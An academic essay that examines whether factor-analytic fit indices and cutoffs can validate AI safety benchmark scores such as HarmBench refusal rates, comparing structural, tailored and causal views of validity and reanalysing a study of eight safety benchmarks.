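For example, suppose a single factor accounts for the correlations among four benchmarks. The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their loadings. The correlation of benchmarks 1 and 2 times that of 3 and 4 must therefore equal the correlation of 1 and 3 times that of 2 and 4, because both products multiply the same four loadings. Now suppose benchmarks 1 and 2 reward refusals and 3 and 4 reward harmless answers, with the correlations from the earlier example (0.64 within each pair and −0.32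 between the pairs). The first product is 0.41 and the second is 0.10, so an evaluator who had claimed that one factor was enough would have to withdraw the claim.

Stewart and colleagues, who audited HarmBench, divide the interpretation of a score into data, a claim and a warrant that connects them. The data are the passes and failures, the claim is that an AI model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently, and the warrant is that a single tendency to refuse drives the responses. If the warrant is true, one dimension should account for most of the pattern in the responses, and two AI models with the same tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given item, whichever companies developed them. Psychometricians call a violation of this second condition differential item functioning. Checking for it requires information from outside the table of responses,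 and ordinary fit indices don't use such information.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a single attribute would produce a one-factor pattern, failing to find that pattern is evidence against a single attribute. Finding it is weaker evidence for one, because many different attributes could produce the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues concede this when they write that selecting a factor model "is not ontology". After a failure, the evaluator can still make narrower claims, such as reporting separate scores for separate kinds of request. Stewart and colleagues add that their checks need few enough resources to run on every new AI model, provided that someone has published the item-level responses.

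Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose senior authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly write that a safety score is useful only if we know what it measures, whether its items add distinct information, and whether the responses reflect the AI model's ordinary behaviour. But their factor analysis is a less demanding structural test because it was exploratory, so it did not test a theory of which benchmarks belong together. They chose the number of factors partly by the conventional CFI cutoff.

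The weakest step in the structural view is judging a score by the model's misfit. An index can miss its cutoff because the score mixes two important attributes, or because two prompts are nearly identical, which hardly matters for the score. Comparing a single index with a single cutoff does not show which of these is the cause.

### The tailored view: no cutoff suits every factor model

*In search of golden rules* (Marsh, Hau and Wen, 2004) objects to using a cutoff as if it were a significance test. A significance test should reject a wrong model more often as the sample grows, but a fixed cutoff can reject it less often. For example, Hu and Bentler's model with a wrongly omitted factor correlation has a true RMSEA just under 0.05. If the cutoff is 0.06, an analyst with a small sample will sometimes reject this model because chance pushes the RMSEA above the cutoff. In a very large sample,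 the RMSEA will stay near its true value, and the analyst will accept the model almost every time. The paper also reports that the indices were better at comparing nested models than at judging a single model on its own.

The journal editorial *Why Psychological Assessment Needs to Start Worrying About Model Fit* states that no "golden rules" hold across all data and models, even for RMSEA, CFI and SRMR. McNeish and Wolf address this by replacing universal cutoffs with cutoffs simulated for the factor model being tested. Their *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models* (2024) acknowledges that earlier versions of this method covered only certain models and response scales, and extends it to more.

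Saris, Satorra and van der Veld (2009), in *Testing Structural Equation Models or Detection of Misspecifications?*, go further and doubt that any overall index can measure how misspecified a model is. They define the size of an error as the difference between a parameter's true value and the value the analyst fixed it at. If two factors correlate at 0.95 and the analyst treats them as one, the error is 0.05. Most researchers would call that harmless, since the two factors are the same for practical purposes. A good index would depend only on the size of this error, but most indices also depend on the loadings, which are unrelated to it.

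The example with six indicators and two factors shows how strong this dependence is. Suppose the two factors correlate at 0.95, all six loadings are equal, and the evaluator fits one factor. With unlimited data, the RMSEA is 0.017 if the loadings are 0.6, 0.051 if they are 0.8, and 0.109 if they are 0.9. An evaluator who replaced noisy indicators with precise ones would therefore go from excellent to unacceptable fit, even though the error in the theory stayed the same.

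Saris and colleagues want a procedure that rejects factor models with errors that matter and keeps those with errors that don't. Sociometric Research Foundation's *Tests of Structural Equation Models* reports that the group came to believe global tests could not do this, and so turned to checking one restriction at a time.

For each parameter that the analyst has fixed, such as a loading or a residual covariance set to zero, their procedure uses three quantities. The modification index estimates how much chi-square would fall if the program were free to estimate that parameter. The expected parameter change estimates how far the parameter would move. Power is the probability that the test would detect an error large enough to matter. The combination leads to one of four verdicts:

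| Modification index | Low power | High power |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | The restriction is wrong | Judge by the size of the expected change |
| Not significant | Inconclusive | No error that matters |

The Sociometric Research Foundation's *Jrule, a Procedure and Program to detect Misspecifications* describes an "inconclusive" verdict that is particularly useful for safety evaluations. With only a few dozen AI models, many restrictions will pass because the test had little chance of detecting an error. An overall index can hide this, but an evaluator who uses the table has to report it.

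The procedure still requires judgment about how large an error must be to matter. It also becomes unwieldy with many items. A one-factor model of HarmBench's 398 items fixes 79,003 residual covariances at zero. Even if all of them were zero, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 4,000 false positives. Hardy and colleagues reduce this problem by looking for violations that recur across many random subsets of items.

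Analysts can also avoid cutoffs by testing predictions. They hide some of the responses, fit the factor model to the rest and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. Extra parameters improve these predictions only if they capture patterns that recur. Stewart and colleagues made this test their main criterion. Hardy and colleagues also used it, partly because they doubted that the usual cutoffs apply to their data. Both groups thus defend the structural view with methods from the tailored one, which seems to me the stronger position.

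### The causal view: the attribute must produce the responses

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A thermometer satisfies both conditions because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the liquid in the tube expand. By this definition, the thermometer's validity does not depend on whether its readings have ever been correlated with anything.

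*Validity and Truth*, a related paper by the same three psychologists, simplifies the definition further: a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute. They meant to contrast this with the prevailing theory, in which validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores and depends on the evidence for that interpretation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, lists five kinds of evidence that the prevailing theory recognises: the content of the items, the processes behind the responses, the internal structure of the responses, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using the scores. Factor analysis provides evidence only about internal structure, so even on the prevailing theory, good fit is only part of the case for a score.

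On the causal account, fit tests have a more basic limitation, because the equation Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ does not specify what the factor is. If a single factor reproduces the correlations among a set of refusal items, the fit is the same whether that factor is a tendency to refuse harmful requests, a tendency to refuse long prompts, or a tendency to apologise that the scoring program mistakes for refusal. More respondents and better cutoffs would not distinguish these explanations, because all three imply the same covariances.

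Lin applies this reasoning to questionnaires written for people. A language model may agree with the statement "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that can come to harm. Researchers have not established that language models have any of these. Good statistics on the answers would not show what, if anything, the score refers to. This objection is weaker against a refusal benchmark, because refusal is a behaviour that developers deliberately train into AI models, so it is much easier to believe that the attribute exists. The second condition, that this attribute causes the scores to vary, is harder to establish.

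Stewart and colleagues accept Borsboom's definition but still use structural tests. They say they did not need to test for causation, because responses with several dimensions already rule out interpreting the score as a single attribute. They are right about that interpretation, but their conclusion does not follow from the definition alone. Borsboom and colleagues require the attribute to cause variation in the scores, but not to be the only cause. A bathroom scale that also responds to damp still measures weight, just less accurately. HarmBench could likewise measure refusal even if some items also depend on how much copyrighted text an AI model has memorised. Finding several dimensions contradicts the stronger claim that refusal alone causes the scores to vary. The structural test is still worth running because people need that stronger claim to hold when they rank AI models by their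 scores.

To test the causal condition directly, researchers would change the attribute and check whether the scores change with it. This is rarely possible with people, but Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers can intervene on AI models by reordering the answer options, controlling the training data or training a model further on a task. A safety evaluator could similarly train one copy of an AI model to refuse harmful requests more often and check whether its benchmark score rises while its other behaviour stays the same.

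### Objections to the tests and to the test-takers

Sühr and colleagues mainly criticize the use of human tests on AI. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. Psychologists calibrate a personality questionnaire on a particular human population, so its loadings may not carry over to AI models, and the trait it measures may not exist in them.

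They also complain that the usual studies could hardly fail to find human-looking averages. On a five-point scale, average human scores are often near the middle; in one reference sample they range from 2.89 to 3.66. A balanced questionnaire reverses the scoring of half its items, so an AI model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on half the items and 2 on the other half. Its average of 3 looks human even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

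The remedy that Sühr and colleagues propose includes factor analysis. They want evidence of measurement invariance, which they define as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of the answers. Respondents at the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of answers, whether they are humans or AI models. CFA can test this by comparing loadings and intercepts between the groups. Sühr and colleagues reject the borrowed questionnaire, but they recommend CFA for validating new tests written for AI.

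HarmBench and most other safety benchmarks were never human tests, so the heart-rate comparison does not apply to them, but two of the concerns still do. A benchmark may measure different things in AI models that were trained differently. It is also unclear what population a collection of AI models represents, because thousands of leaderboard entries descend from a few original systems and new models keep replacing old ones.

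*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises CFA itself. The paper studies AI models that play human characters, each based on a written profile, as stand-ins for people in social experiments. Other researchers give such characters a personality questionnaire and use CFA to check whether the answers have the same structure as human ones. Bai and colleagues call it "both trivial and irrelevant" to treat the result as a measure of the AI model's ability. Human groups from different countries often fail this kind of comparison with each other, so an AI model could pass only by resembling humans more closely than human populations resemble one another. If every AI model fails, the test cannot show which is closest to humans or whether the models are improving, so Bai and colleagues argue that the field needs a different kind of measure.

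This is a good argument against using a pass or a fail to track progress, but it does not show that CFA is irrelevant to AI responses in general. Fit indices are continuous, so a researcher could follow their improvement over time, and Bai and colleagues write that CFA is "not incorrect". A safety evaluator, by contrast, needs to find out whether a score supports a particular interpretation now, and a strict test suits that purpose. The two groups of researchers also disagree about the remedy. Bai and colleagues would keep the human questionnaires, because they aim to imitate humans, and drop CFA, while Sühr and colleagues would do the opposite.

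### Where the views part

The three views differ on four questions, and there is evidence relevant to each. In the table below, the tailored view's answer about samples is inferred from its general approach, because its main proponents write about psychological data, not AI models. The causal view's answer comes from Sühr and colleagues, not from Borsboom, whose definition does not mention samples.

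| Question | Structural view | Tailored view | Causal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do standard cutoffs work? | Well enough to help reject poor structures, alongside other evidence | Not across different factor models and data; simulate new ones or inspect single restrictions | Even a reliable cutoff would not show that the score measures the attribute |
| Do comparisons between factor models find real structure? | They can show that one dimension is too few | They are more trustworthy than cutoffs, especially if the better model also predicts hidden responses | They find patterns in covariances, which can have several causes |
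| Do AI models form a usable sample? | Yes, for conclusions about the AI models tested | Only if the test allows for the sample's size and the family ties within it | Not until researchers say what population they mean |
| Is a factor that fits the intended one? | Not necessarily, so its meaning needs separate evidence | Fit cannot show this, but residuals can expose an unintended cause | Only if changing the attribute changes the scores |

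## Whether standard cutoffs separate right models from wrong ones

A cutoff for a fit index is useful if correct factor models usually pass it and seriously wrong ones usually fail. Saris and colleagues objected that the indices depend on the loadings as well as on how wrong the model is. The number of indicators, the estimation method and the response format also affect the indices, and in safety data several of these are unusual at once.

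### The same error with precise and noisy indicators

Suppose an evaluator has six indicators, three that measure refusals of requests about weapons and three that measure refusals of requests about fraud. The two kinds of refusal reflect separate tendencies that correlate at 0.7, but the evaluator claims that there is a single tendency to refuse. The evaluator therefore fits one factor by unweighted least squares, which chooses the loadings that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Every indicator has a variance of 1 and the same true loading, λ.

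Two indicators of the same kind then correlate at λ², and there are 6 such pairs. Two indicators of different kinds correlate at 0.7λ², and there are 9 of those. All six indicators are equally good, so the program gives them equal loadings, and the one-factor model predicts the same correlation for all 15 pairs. The best single prediction is the average:

(6λ² + 9 × 0.7λ²) / 15 = 0.82λ²

The model therefore predicts 0.18λ² too little for each pair of the same kind and 0.12λ² too much for each mixed pair. SRMR averages the squared errors over the 21 distinct entries of the matrix, including six zeros on the diagonal:

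SRMR = √[(6 × 0.18² + 9 × 0.12²) × λ⁴ / 21] = 0.124λ²

The residuals are proportional to the square of the loading, so they shrink quickly as loadings get weaker. The table adds RMSEA and CFI for the same mistake, assuming maximum likelihood estimation and unlimited data, and compares the results with Hu and Bentler's cutoffs of 0.08 for SRMR, 0.06 for RMSEA and 0.95 for CFI.

| Loading | SRMR | RMSEA | CFI | Cutoffs passed |
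|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.101 | 0.375 | 0.760 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.079 | 0.219 | 0.849 | SRMR |
| 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.921 | SRMR |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.951 | All three |

The evaluator's theory is equally wrong in every row. But with loadings of 0.4, 84% of each indicator's variance is noise, and the second factor has to be detected from the difference between correlations of 0.16 within factors and 0.11 between them. With loadings of 0.9, those correlations are 0.81 and 0.57. A developer who wrote vaguer prompts or used a less reliable scoring program could therefore get a wrong model to pass cutoffs it would otherwise clearly fail.

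How the indicators are divided between attributes also matters. If five indicators measured weapons refusals and only one measured fraud refusals, a single factor would fit perfectly, because a loading of 0.7λ for the fraud indicator would reproduce every correlation. A one-factor test therefore cannot detect a separate attribute that has only one indicator.

Noisy indicators can also make correct models appear to fit badly. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, simulated correct one-factor models with six indicators, 200 respondents and skewed answers on a seven-point scale. To keep 95% of these models, the CFI cutoff had to be 0.979 when the loadings were 0.8, but only 0.813 when they were 0.4. The wrong model in the last row of the table has a CFI of 0.951. At that noise level, a cutoff low enough to keep the correct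 model will usually keep the wrong one too, and the usual cutoff of 0.95 will both reject correct models and accept wrong ones.

No cutoff would fix this, because the data contain too little information. With 200 respondents and loadings of 0.4, chi-square averages about 11 for the wrong factor model and 9 for a correct one. An evaluator would need to test roughly 1,500 AI models for the chi-square test to reject the wrong factor model 80% of the time.

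### What the simulations found

Groskurth and colleagues review earlier studies of this effect, including ones by Hancock and Mueller and by Heene and colleagues, which found that chi-square, RMSEA and SRMR get worse for wrong models as loadings rise. Studies disagree about CFI, because stronger loadings increase both the tested model's misfit and the baseline model's.

According to *In search of golden rules*, many of the models that Hu and Bentler deliberately made wrong in their simulation fit well enough that even the new, stricter cutoffs should have accepted them. The simulation may also have limited relevance to most total scores, which assume a one-factor model, because the errors it tested, a missing factor correlation and a missing second loading, cannot occur in a model with only one factor.

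Groskurth and colleagues simulated a wider range of conditions, drawing 1,000 samples for each combination, or about 6 million datasets in all. They varied the loadings (0.4, 0.6 or 0.8), the sample size (200, 500 or 2,000), the number of indicators (6 or 12), the number and skewness of the response options, and the estimation method. In one set of conditions, they fitted one factor to data from two factors that correlated at 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. In another, they fitted models that omitted cross-loadings of 0.2 or 0.3.

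On average, all the indices got worse as the two merged factors became more distinct or the missing loadings became larger. An index is therefore informative when an evaluator compares models that are otherwise similar. But among the wrong models, the indices were often more strongly related to features such as the size of the loadings than to the size of the error, so a reader cannot tell from a CFI of 0.93 alone whether it reflects the error or those other features.

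When two factors correlated at 0.3, leaving out more second loadings made the fit look better, even though the model was more wrong. This happened because the estimated correlation between the factors rose to compensate. The median estimate was 0.30 with no missing loadings, 0.46 when a sixth of the indicators were missing one, and 0.54 when a third were. A safety evaluator could likewise conclude that refusing weapons requests and refusing fraud requests are closely related, when some of the prompts actually depend on both tendencies.

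### RMSEA with few degrees of freedom

RMSEA has a further weakness in small factor models, which Kenny, Kaniskan and McCoach studied in 2015. With few degrees of freedom, chance variation in chi-square has a large effect on the index. It exceeds 0.06 whenever

χ² > df × [1 + 0.0036 × (N − 1)]

With 200 respondents, a model fails the cutoff when its chi-square exceeds 1.72 times its degrees of freedom. A correct model fails in about 19% of samples if it has 1 degree of freedom, 13% if it has 5, and 0.1% if it has 50. A correct model of four or five benchmarks is therefore much more likely to fail the same cutoff than a correct model of twelve.

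Even with few degrees of freedom, a high RMSEA can reflect more than chance. The RMSEA of 0.141 that Tessier posted on the Mplus forum implies a chi-square of about 61 on 5 degrees of freedom, which chance would almost never produce. When degrees of freedom are few, the evaluator should check chi-square and the confidence interval before deciding whether a high RMSEA indicates misfit.

### Items that almost every AI model passes

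Most safety items are pass or fail, and many are easy. An analyst can treat the zeros and ones as ordinary numbers and use maximum likelihood, but this weakens the correlations much as noise does. If the tendencies behind two items correlate at 0.64 and half of the AI models pass each item, the scores correlate at 0.44. If 94% pass each item, the scores correlate at 0.32. In the weapons and fraud example with loadings of 0.8, SRMR would fall from 0.079 to 0.061 at the 50% pass rate and to 0.056 at the 94% pass rate.

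Unequal pass rates can have the opposite effect. An item with a 94% pass rate and one with a 50% pass rate cannot correlate above 0.25, even if the same tendency fully determines both. Items of similar difficulty therefore tend to correlate more strongly with each other, so a correct one-factor model can appear to need a second factor that reflects only difficulty. A suite that mixes easy and hard prompts has both problems, and their combined effect on the fit indices is unpredictable in general.

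Tetrachoric correlations estimate the relation between the underlying tendencies, so in principle they avoid both problems. Analysts usually combine them with diagonally weighted least squares (DWLS), which gives more weight to the more precise correlations. A common variant, WLSMV, also corrects the chi-square. Groskurth and colleagues report that Xia and Yang found better values of chi-square, CFI and RMSEA for wrong models under DWLS than under maximum likelihood. Their own simulation mostly agreed, but the effect reversed when the model left out second loadings and the factors were uncorrelated. Hu and Bentler derived their best-known cutoffs for maximum likelihood, so an evaluator who applies them to DWLS results will often accept wrong models.

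Groskurth and colleagues calculated cutoffs for a one-factor model with six five-point items, loadings of 0.6 and 200 respondents, estimated by WLSMV. Cutoffs that reject only 5% of correct models would be 0.972 for CFI, 0.048 for SRMR and 0.068 for RMSEA. The CFI and SRMR cutoffs are stricter than the standard values, while the RMSEA cutoff is more lenient.

Whether a model passes a cutoff can even depend on which program calculates the fit index. The software documentation *Understanding Fit Indices in OpenMx and umx* describes a dataset whose items have two, three or four categories, for which lavaan gives a CFI of 0.961 and umx gives 0.758. The documentation attributes the gap to how lavaan's standard method calculates the baseline model's chi-square. An evaluator using a cutoff of 0.95 would accept the factor model with lavaan and reject it with umx.

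Tetrachoric correlations can be unreliable when nearly every AI model passes. The program estimates each correlation from four counts: the AI models that pass both items, fail both, fail only the first, and fail only the second. With 81 AI models and two items that each have a 94% pass rate, about five AI models fail each item. If the underlying tendencies to pass the two items correlate at 0.64, the expected number of AI models that fail both is 1.75, and in about 17% of samples none do. The estimate then goes to −1 unless the program adds a small number to the empty cell. If every AI model that fails one item also fails the other, the estimate can go to +1. A few such values can distort the whole correlation matrix, and the effect on each fit index depends on where they fall and how the program corrects them.

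The large simulation by Groskurth and colleagues does not help here. Its design was reasonable for psychological questionnaires, but it leaves out the conditions of HELM Safety. It had at least 200 respondents and at least three response options, and it replaced any sample in which fewer than five respondents had chosen some response option. In samples of 81 AI models, an item with a 94% pass rate would fall below that minimum nearly half the time.

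When there are more items than AI models, as with HarmBench, the determinant of the observed covariance matrix is zero, so the discrepancy F and the indices based on it are undefined. SRMR can still be calculated, but with 81 respondents the sampling error in each correlation is typically about 0.11, so even a correct factor model of all the items would probably exceed the 0.08 cutoff.

In the following table, "better" means that the condition moves the index toward passing.

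| Condition | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model, weaker loadings | Better | Depends on the error | Better |
| Correct model, weaker loadings | No clear effect | Worse | Worse |
| Wrong model, more indicators | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Correct model, few degrees of freedom | Often worse by chance | No general direction | No general direction |
| Wrong model, DWLS instead of maximum likelihood | Usually better | Usually better | Not better |
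| Wrong model, skewed responses | Slightly better | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| Correct model, skewed responses | Slightly worse | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| Empty cells in tetrachoric tables | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| More items than AI models | Undefined under maximum likelihood | Undefined under maximum likelihood | Worse |

The rows on skewness come from questionnaires with mild skew. For items with pass rates above 90%, the word "slightly" may not apply.

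### Simulating a cutoff for one factor model

If the right cutoff depends on the conditions, an evaluator can simulate those conditions and calculate it. McNeish and Wolf, in *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models*, made this practical with free software. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fit the factor model to the real data, and note the estimated loadings, the factor correlations and the sample size.
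2. Treat those estimates as the truth. Generate several hundred artificial samples of the same size, fit the model to each, and record the indices. This gives the range of values for a correct model.
3. Add an error to the truth, and generate another set of samples from this altered version. Fit the original model, which is now wrong, to each of them, and record the indices again.
4. Look for a value that at least 95% of the wrong models fail and at most 5% of the correct ones fail. If there is none, relax the requirement to 90% and 10%. If there is still none, the index has no usable cutoff for this model and sample.
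5. Compare the index from the real data with the cutoff.

The third step determines what the cutoff means. For models with several factors, the software adds second loadings, as Hu and Bentler did. *Dynamic Fit Index (DFI) Cutoffs for CFA Models* explains that the software offers one fewer level of error than the model has factors. For a one-factor model, it adds residual correlations of 0.3 between items. *Dynamic Fit Index (DFI) Cutoffs for CFA Models with Categorical Variables* documents a later extension that accounts for the number of response categories and how often respondents choose each one. This extension suits safety items better, although the simulated data will have the same empty cells as the real data.

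Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, leave the choice of error to the researcher and also test the indices. For each index, they calculate the probability that a randomly chosen wrong model looks worse than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means the wrong model always looks worse, and 0.5 means the index does no better than chance. They provisionally use only indices that reach 0.8. In the weapons and fraud example with loadings of 0.4 and 200 respondents, chi-square would reach only about 0.6, so the evaluator would learn that the data cannot show whether the model is correct.

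Groskurth and colleagues demonstrated tailored cutoffs on five questions about negative feelings from a self-esteem scale, which 468 British adults answered. The serious error they chose to detect was fitting one factor when the answers reflect two factors that correlate at 0.7. The one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.074, which fails the standard cutoff of 0.06 but passes the tailored one of 0.097. It also passed the tailored cutoffs for CFI (0.972) and SRMR (0.031), both much stricter than the standard values. In the simulation, these cutoffs classified every model correctly, and Groskurth and colleagues accepted the one-factor model.

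The chi-square of 17.97 on 5 degrees of freedom was below the cutoff of 28.03, but a correct model would reach a value that high in only about 0.3% of samples. The exact position of the cutoff means little when the chi-square values from simulated correct and wrong models do not overlap, because any value in the gap separates them equally well. The result shows that a single factor fits these data better than it would fit data from two factors correlating at 0.7, but it is not good evidence that a single factor produced them.

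Methods that need less computation are somewhat less flexible. An analyst can calculate cutoffs from the theoretical chi-square distribution, but this assumes normally distributed items and gives no cutoff for SRMR. Regression formulas predict cutoffs from earlier simulations and become unreliable for conditions those simulations did not include. The bootstrap transforms the real data so that the model fits exactly, then resamples the transformed data many times. This preserves many peculiarities of the data, but the transformation turns zeros and ones into fractions, so the usual form of the bootstrap does not suit pass-or-fail items.

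Tailored cutoffs are also harder to interpret than they look, and McNeish and Wolf acknowledge that researchers do not always read them the same way. Their newer method labels fit as close, fair or mediocre by the size of the error assumed in the simulation. *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form*, which applies the method, notes that it gives no cutoff for SRMR. The labels still apply only to the factor model and kind of error that were simulated.

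### Locating the error

The modification indices and expected parameter changes that Saris and colleagues use can locate an error, and the program calculates them without refitting anything. For a parameter that the analyst fixed at zero, it finds how steeply the log-likelihood would rise if the parameter moved away from zero. Call this slope U. It also calculates the information I, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameter once all the others have adjusted. Then

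modification index = U² / I and expected parameter change = U / I

Suppose the evaluator in the weapons and fraud example has 200 AI models and loadings of 0.8. Without sampling error, each of the six pairs of indicators of the same kind has a modification index of about 19 and an expected change of +0.19. Each of the nine mixed pairs has a modification index of about 9 and an expected change of −0.13. All 15 indices exceed the 5% limit of 3.84, so all 15 restrictions look wrong. The signs match what a missing factor produces, because indicators of the same kind correlate more than the factor model allows and indicators of different kinds correlate less.

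An evaluator who looks only at the largest modification index will miss this. They will free one residual covariance, then another, and after a few rounds the "one-factor" model will fit well. The second factor will still be there, but it will be recorded as a handful of residual covariances between prompts. Each modification index is calculated as if the rest of the model were right, so evaluators should read the whole pattern before changing anything.

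With loadings of 0.4, the modification indices in the same example fall below 0.4 and the expected changes are 0.05 or less. The test would detect a residual covariance of 0.1 only about 24% of the time. The result is therefore "inconclusive" under the procedure of Saris and colleagues, although the fit would count as good under the standard cutoffs.

Global indices can miss errors in factor models of real benchmarks. Across random subsets of capability items, Hardy and colleagues found pairs that stayed related under every factor structure they tried, including those with an RMSEA of 0.04 or 0.05. The most significant cases in which the factor models predicted too strong a relation involved MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, and IFEval, which tests whether AI models follow explicit instructions. Hardy and colleagues suggest that some training practices raise one score while lowering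 the other.

### The case for a fixed standard

The best reason to keep fixed cutoffs is that nobody can adjust them to suit a result. A developer whose safety score fails a test has an interest in finding the test too strict, and tailored cutoffs make that easier. In the weapons and fraud example with loadings of 0.6, the one-factor model has an RMSEA of 0.09 if the two factors correlate at 0.7 and about 0.18 if they correlate at 0.3. A developer who declares that only a correlation of 0.3 would be serious can justify a much higher cutoff. Groskurth and colleagues concede that their method gives researchers more freedom. They allow researchers to assume a larger error and repeat the simulation if the first one separates the models poorly, provided they explain the change.

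Fixed cutoffs also let researchers plan a sample size before they have any data. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) did this calculation for a questionnaire about people's reliance on AI. With RMSEAs of 0.05 for close fit and 0.08 for poor fit, 250 people would give a power of 0.88 for a model with 53 degrees of freedom. The same sample would give a power of only about 0.3 for a model with 8 degrees of freedom, so evaluators can also use the method to identify when a small factor model cannot support a conclusion.

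But a standard set in advance can still be lenient. The preregistration for *Validation of the Parent-report Pandemic Anxiety Scale (PAS-P)* included both fixed and dynamic cutoffs, which is good practice. It also counted indices within 0.20 of the fixed cutoffs as "partial success". Read literally, that rule would allow an RMSEA of 0.28 or a CFI of 0.75.

Fixed cutoffs haven't prevented weak models from being published. *Evaluating model fit of measurement models in confirmatory factor analysis* (Goretzko, 2023) examined 221 published studies, partly with tailored cutoffs, and found reason to doubt the fit in many of them. Many studies also left out results needed to recheck the fit, and a shared cutoff gives little protection if readers cannot verify the values that met it.

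An evaluator can prevent a cutoff from being chosen to fit the results by committing in advance to the model error it should detect, rather than to a fixed number. For a refusal score, the evaluator might decide that a correlation below 0.9 between two kinds of refusal would rule out reporting a single total. If the evaluator publishes this decision with the simulation code, the code then sets the cutoff once the data arrive. This keeps the cutoff suited to the data while preventing the developer from choosing a convenient error afterwards.

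Such a commitment also lets evaluators work out in advance what a study can detect. With 81 AI models and six indicators that load at 0.8, the chi-square test will almost always reject a single factor if the two kinds of refusal correlate at 0.7, but less than half the time if they correlate at 0.9. An evaluator who considers the difference between 0.9 and 1 important therefore needs more AI models or better indicators.

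## What the indices said about eight safety benchmarks

In August 2026 Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, working with the UK AI Security Institute, used fit indices to decide how many distinct attributes eight safety benchmarks measure, and settled on three. However, the criteria they used give different numbers, and the third factor may come from how two of the benchmarks were scored.

### From 5,255 items to eight abilities

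The researchers gave 192 AI models 5,255 items and collected one reply to each. They removed items that went unanswered or did not vary across the AI models, which left 5,067. Of the AI models, 169 had replies on all eight benchmarks. The scoring program failed on at least one item for 35 of these, so the factor analysis used the other 134. If scoring failed more often on unusual replies, the remaining AI models are more alike than the original set.

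The researchers first fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark separately, which gave each AI model one estimated ability per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the resulting table of 134 rows and 8 columns.

The first stage estimates thousands of item parameters from fewer than 200 AI models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that IRT was developed for. An item may happen to separate the AI models perfectly, for example, which drives its estimated discrimination toward infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors that pull extreme values back, and checked the result by splitting the AI models into two halves. They picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained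 in the other. The priors raised the share that remained from 28% to 68% for AdvBench, and from 38% to 76% for HarmBench.

HarmBench probably measures more than one ability, although the first stage assumes it measures only one. Stewart and colleagues represented it with three factors, for standard, contextual and copyright requests, and 100 of the 296 HarmBench items in the eight-benchmark study fall outside the standard category. The research institute Ai2 found a similar problem in WildJailbreak, another safety benchmark, where the harmful prompts were more closely related to safety and the harmless ones to general reasoning. If a benchmark measures two abilities, its single estimate combines them, and the second stage can't separate them.

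Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that errors in the ability estimates would only weaken the correlations between benchmarks, so the shared structure they found is, if anything, understated. That holds for random errors, but two benchmarks that use the same flawed scoring program can have related errors, which can strengthen the correlation between them.

### Degrees of freedom and fit

The second stage was exploratory, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the factors only after seeing the loadings. They wrote in a blog post that they had "eyeballed carefully" to choose the names, which could use more validation.

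Eight abilities have 8 variances and 28 covariances, or 36 numbers to reproduce. With m factors, the program estimates 8m loadings and 8 residual variances. Rotating the factors leaves the implied covariances unchanged, so m(m − 1)/2 of the loadings are not really free. The degrees of freedom are therefore

df = 36 − 8m − 8 + m(m − 1)/2

This gives 20, 13, 7 and 2 degrees of freedom for models with one to four factors. A five-factor model would have −2, meaning more free parameters than numbers to reproduce, so eight benchmarks let us test at most four factors.

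| Factors | Degrees of freedom | Variance explained | Reported fit | Chance that a correct model exceeds an RMSEA of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 | 8% |
| 2 | 13 | 69% | CFI 0.88 | 12% |
| 3 | 7 | 77% | CFI 0.97 | 17% |
| 4 | 2 | Not reported | RMSEA above the cutoff | 23% |

The last column, calculated from the chi-square distribution for 134 respondents, shows that chance cannot explain the one-factor model's failure. An RMSEA of 0.32 with 20 degrees of freedom implies a chi-square of about 290, whereas a correct model would average 20.

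The percentages are shares of the variance in the eight abilities, not in the thousands of item responses, although the blog post describes the 77% as variation "across all the items". Each standardized ability has a variance of 1, so the total is 8. Adding a third factor explains a further 8% of that total, or 0.64, which is less than the variance of a single benchmark.

RMSEA was above the cutoff of 0.06 with every number of factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to a known limitation of RMSEA with few indicators. The table partly supports this explanation, since a correct three-factor model would miss the cutoff about one time in six. But the RMSEA implied by their published results is too far above the cutoff to be explained by chance.

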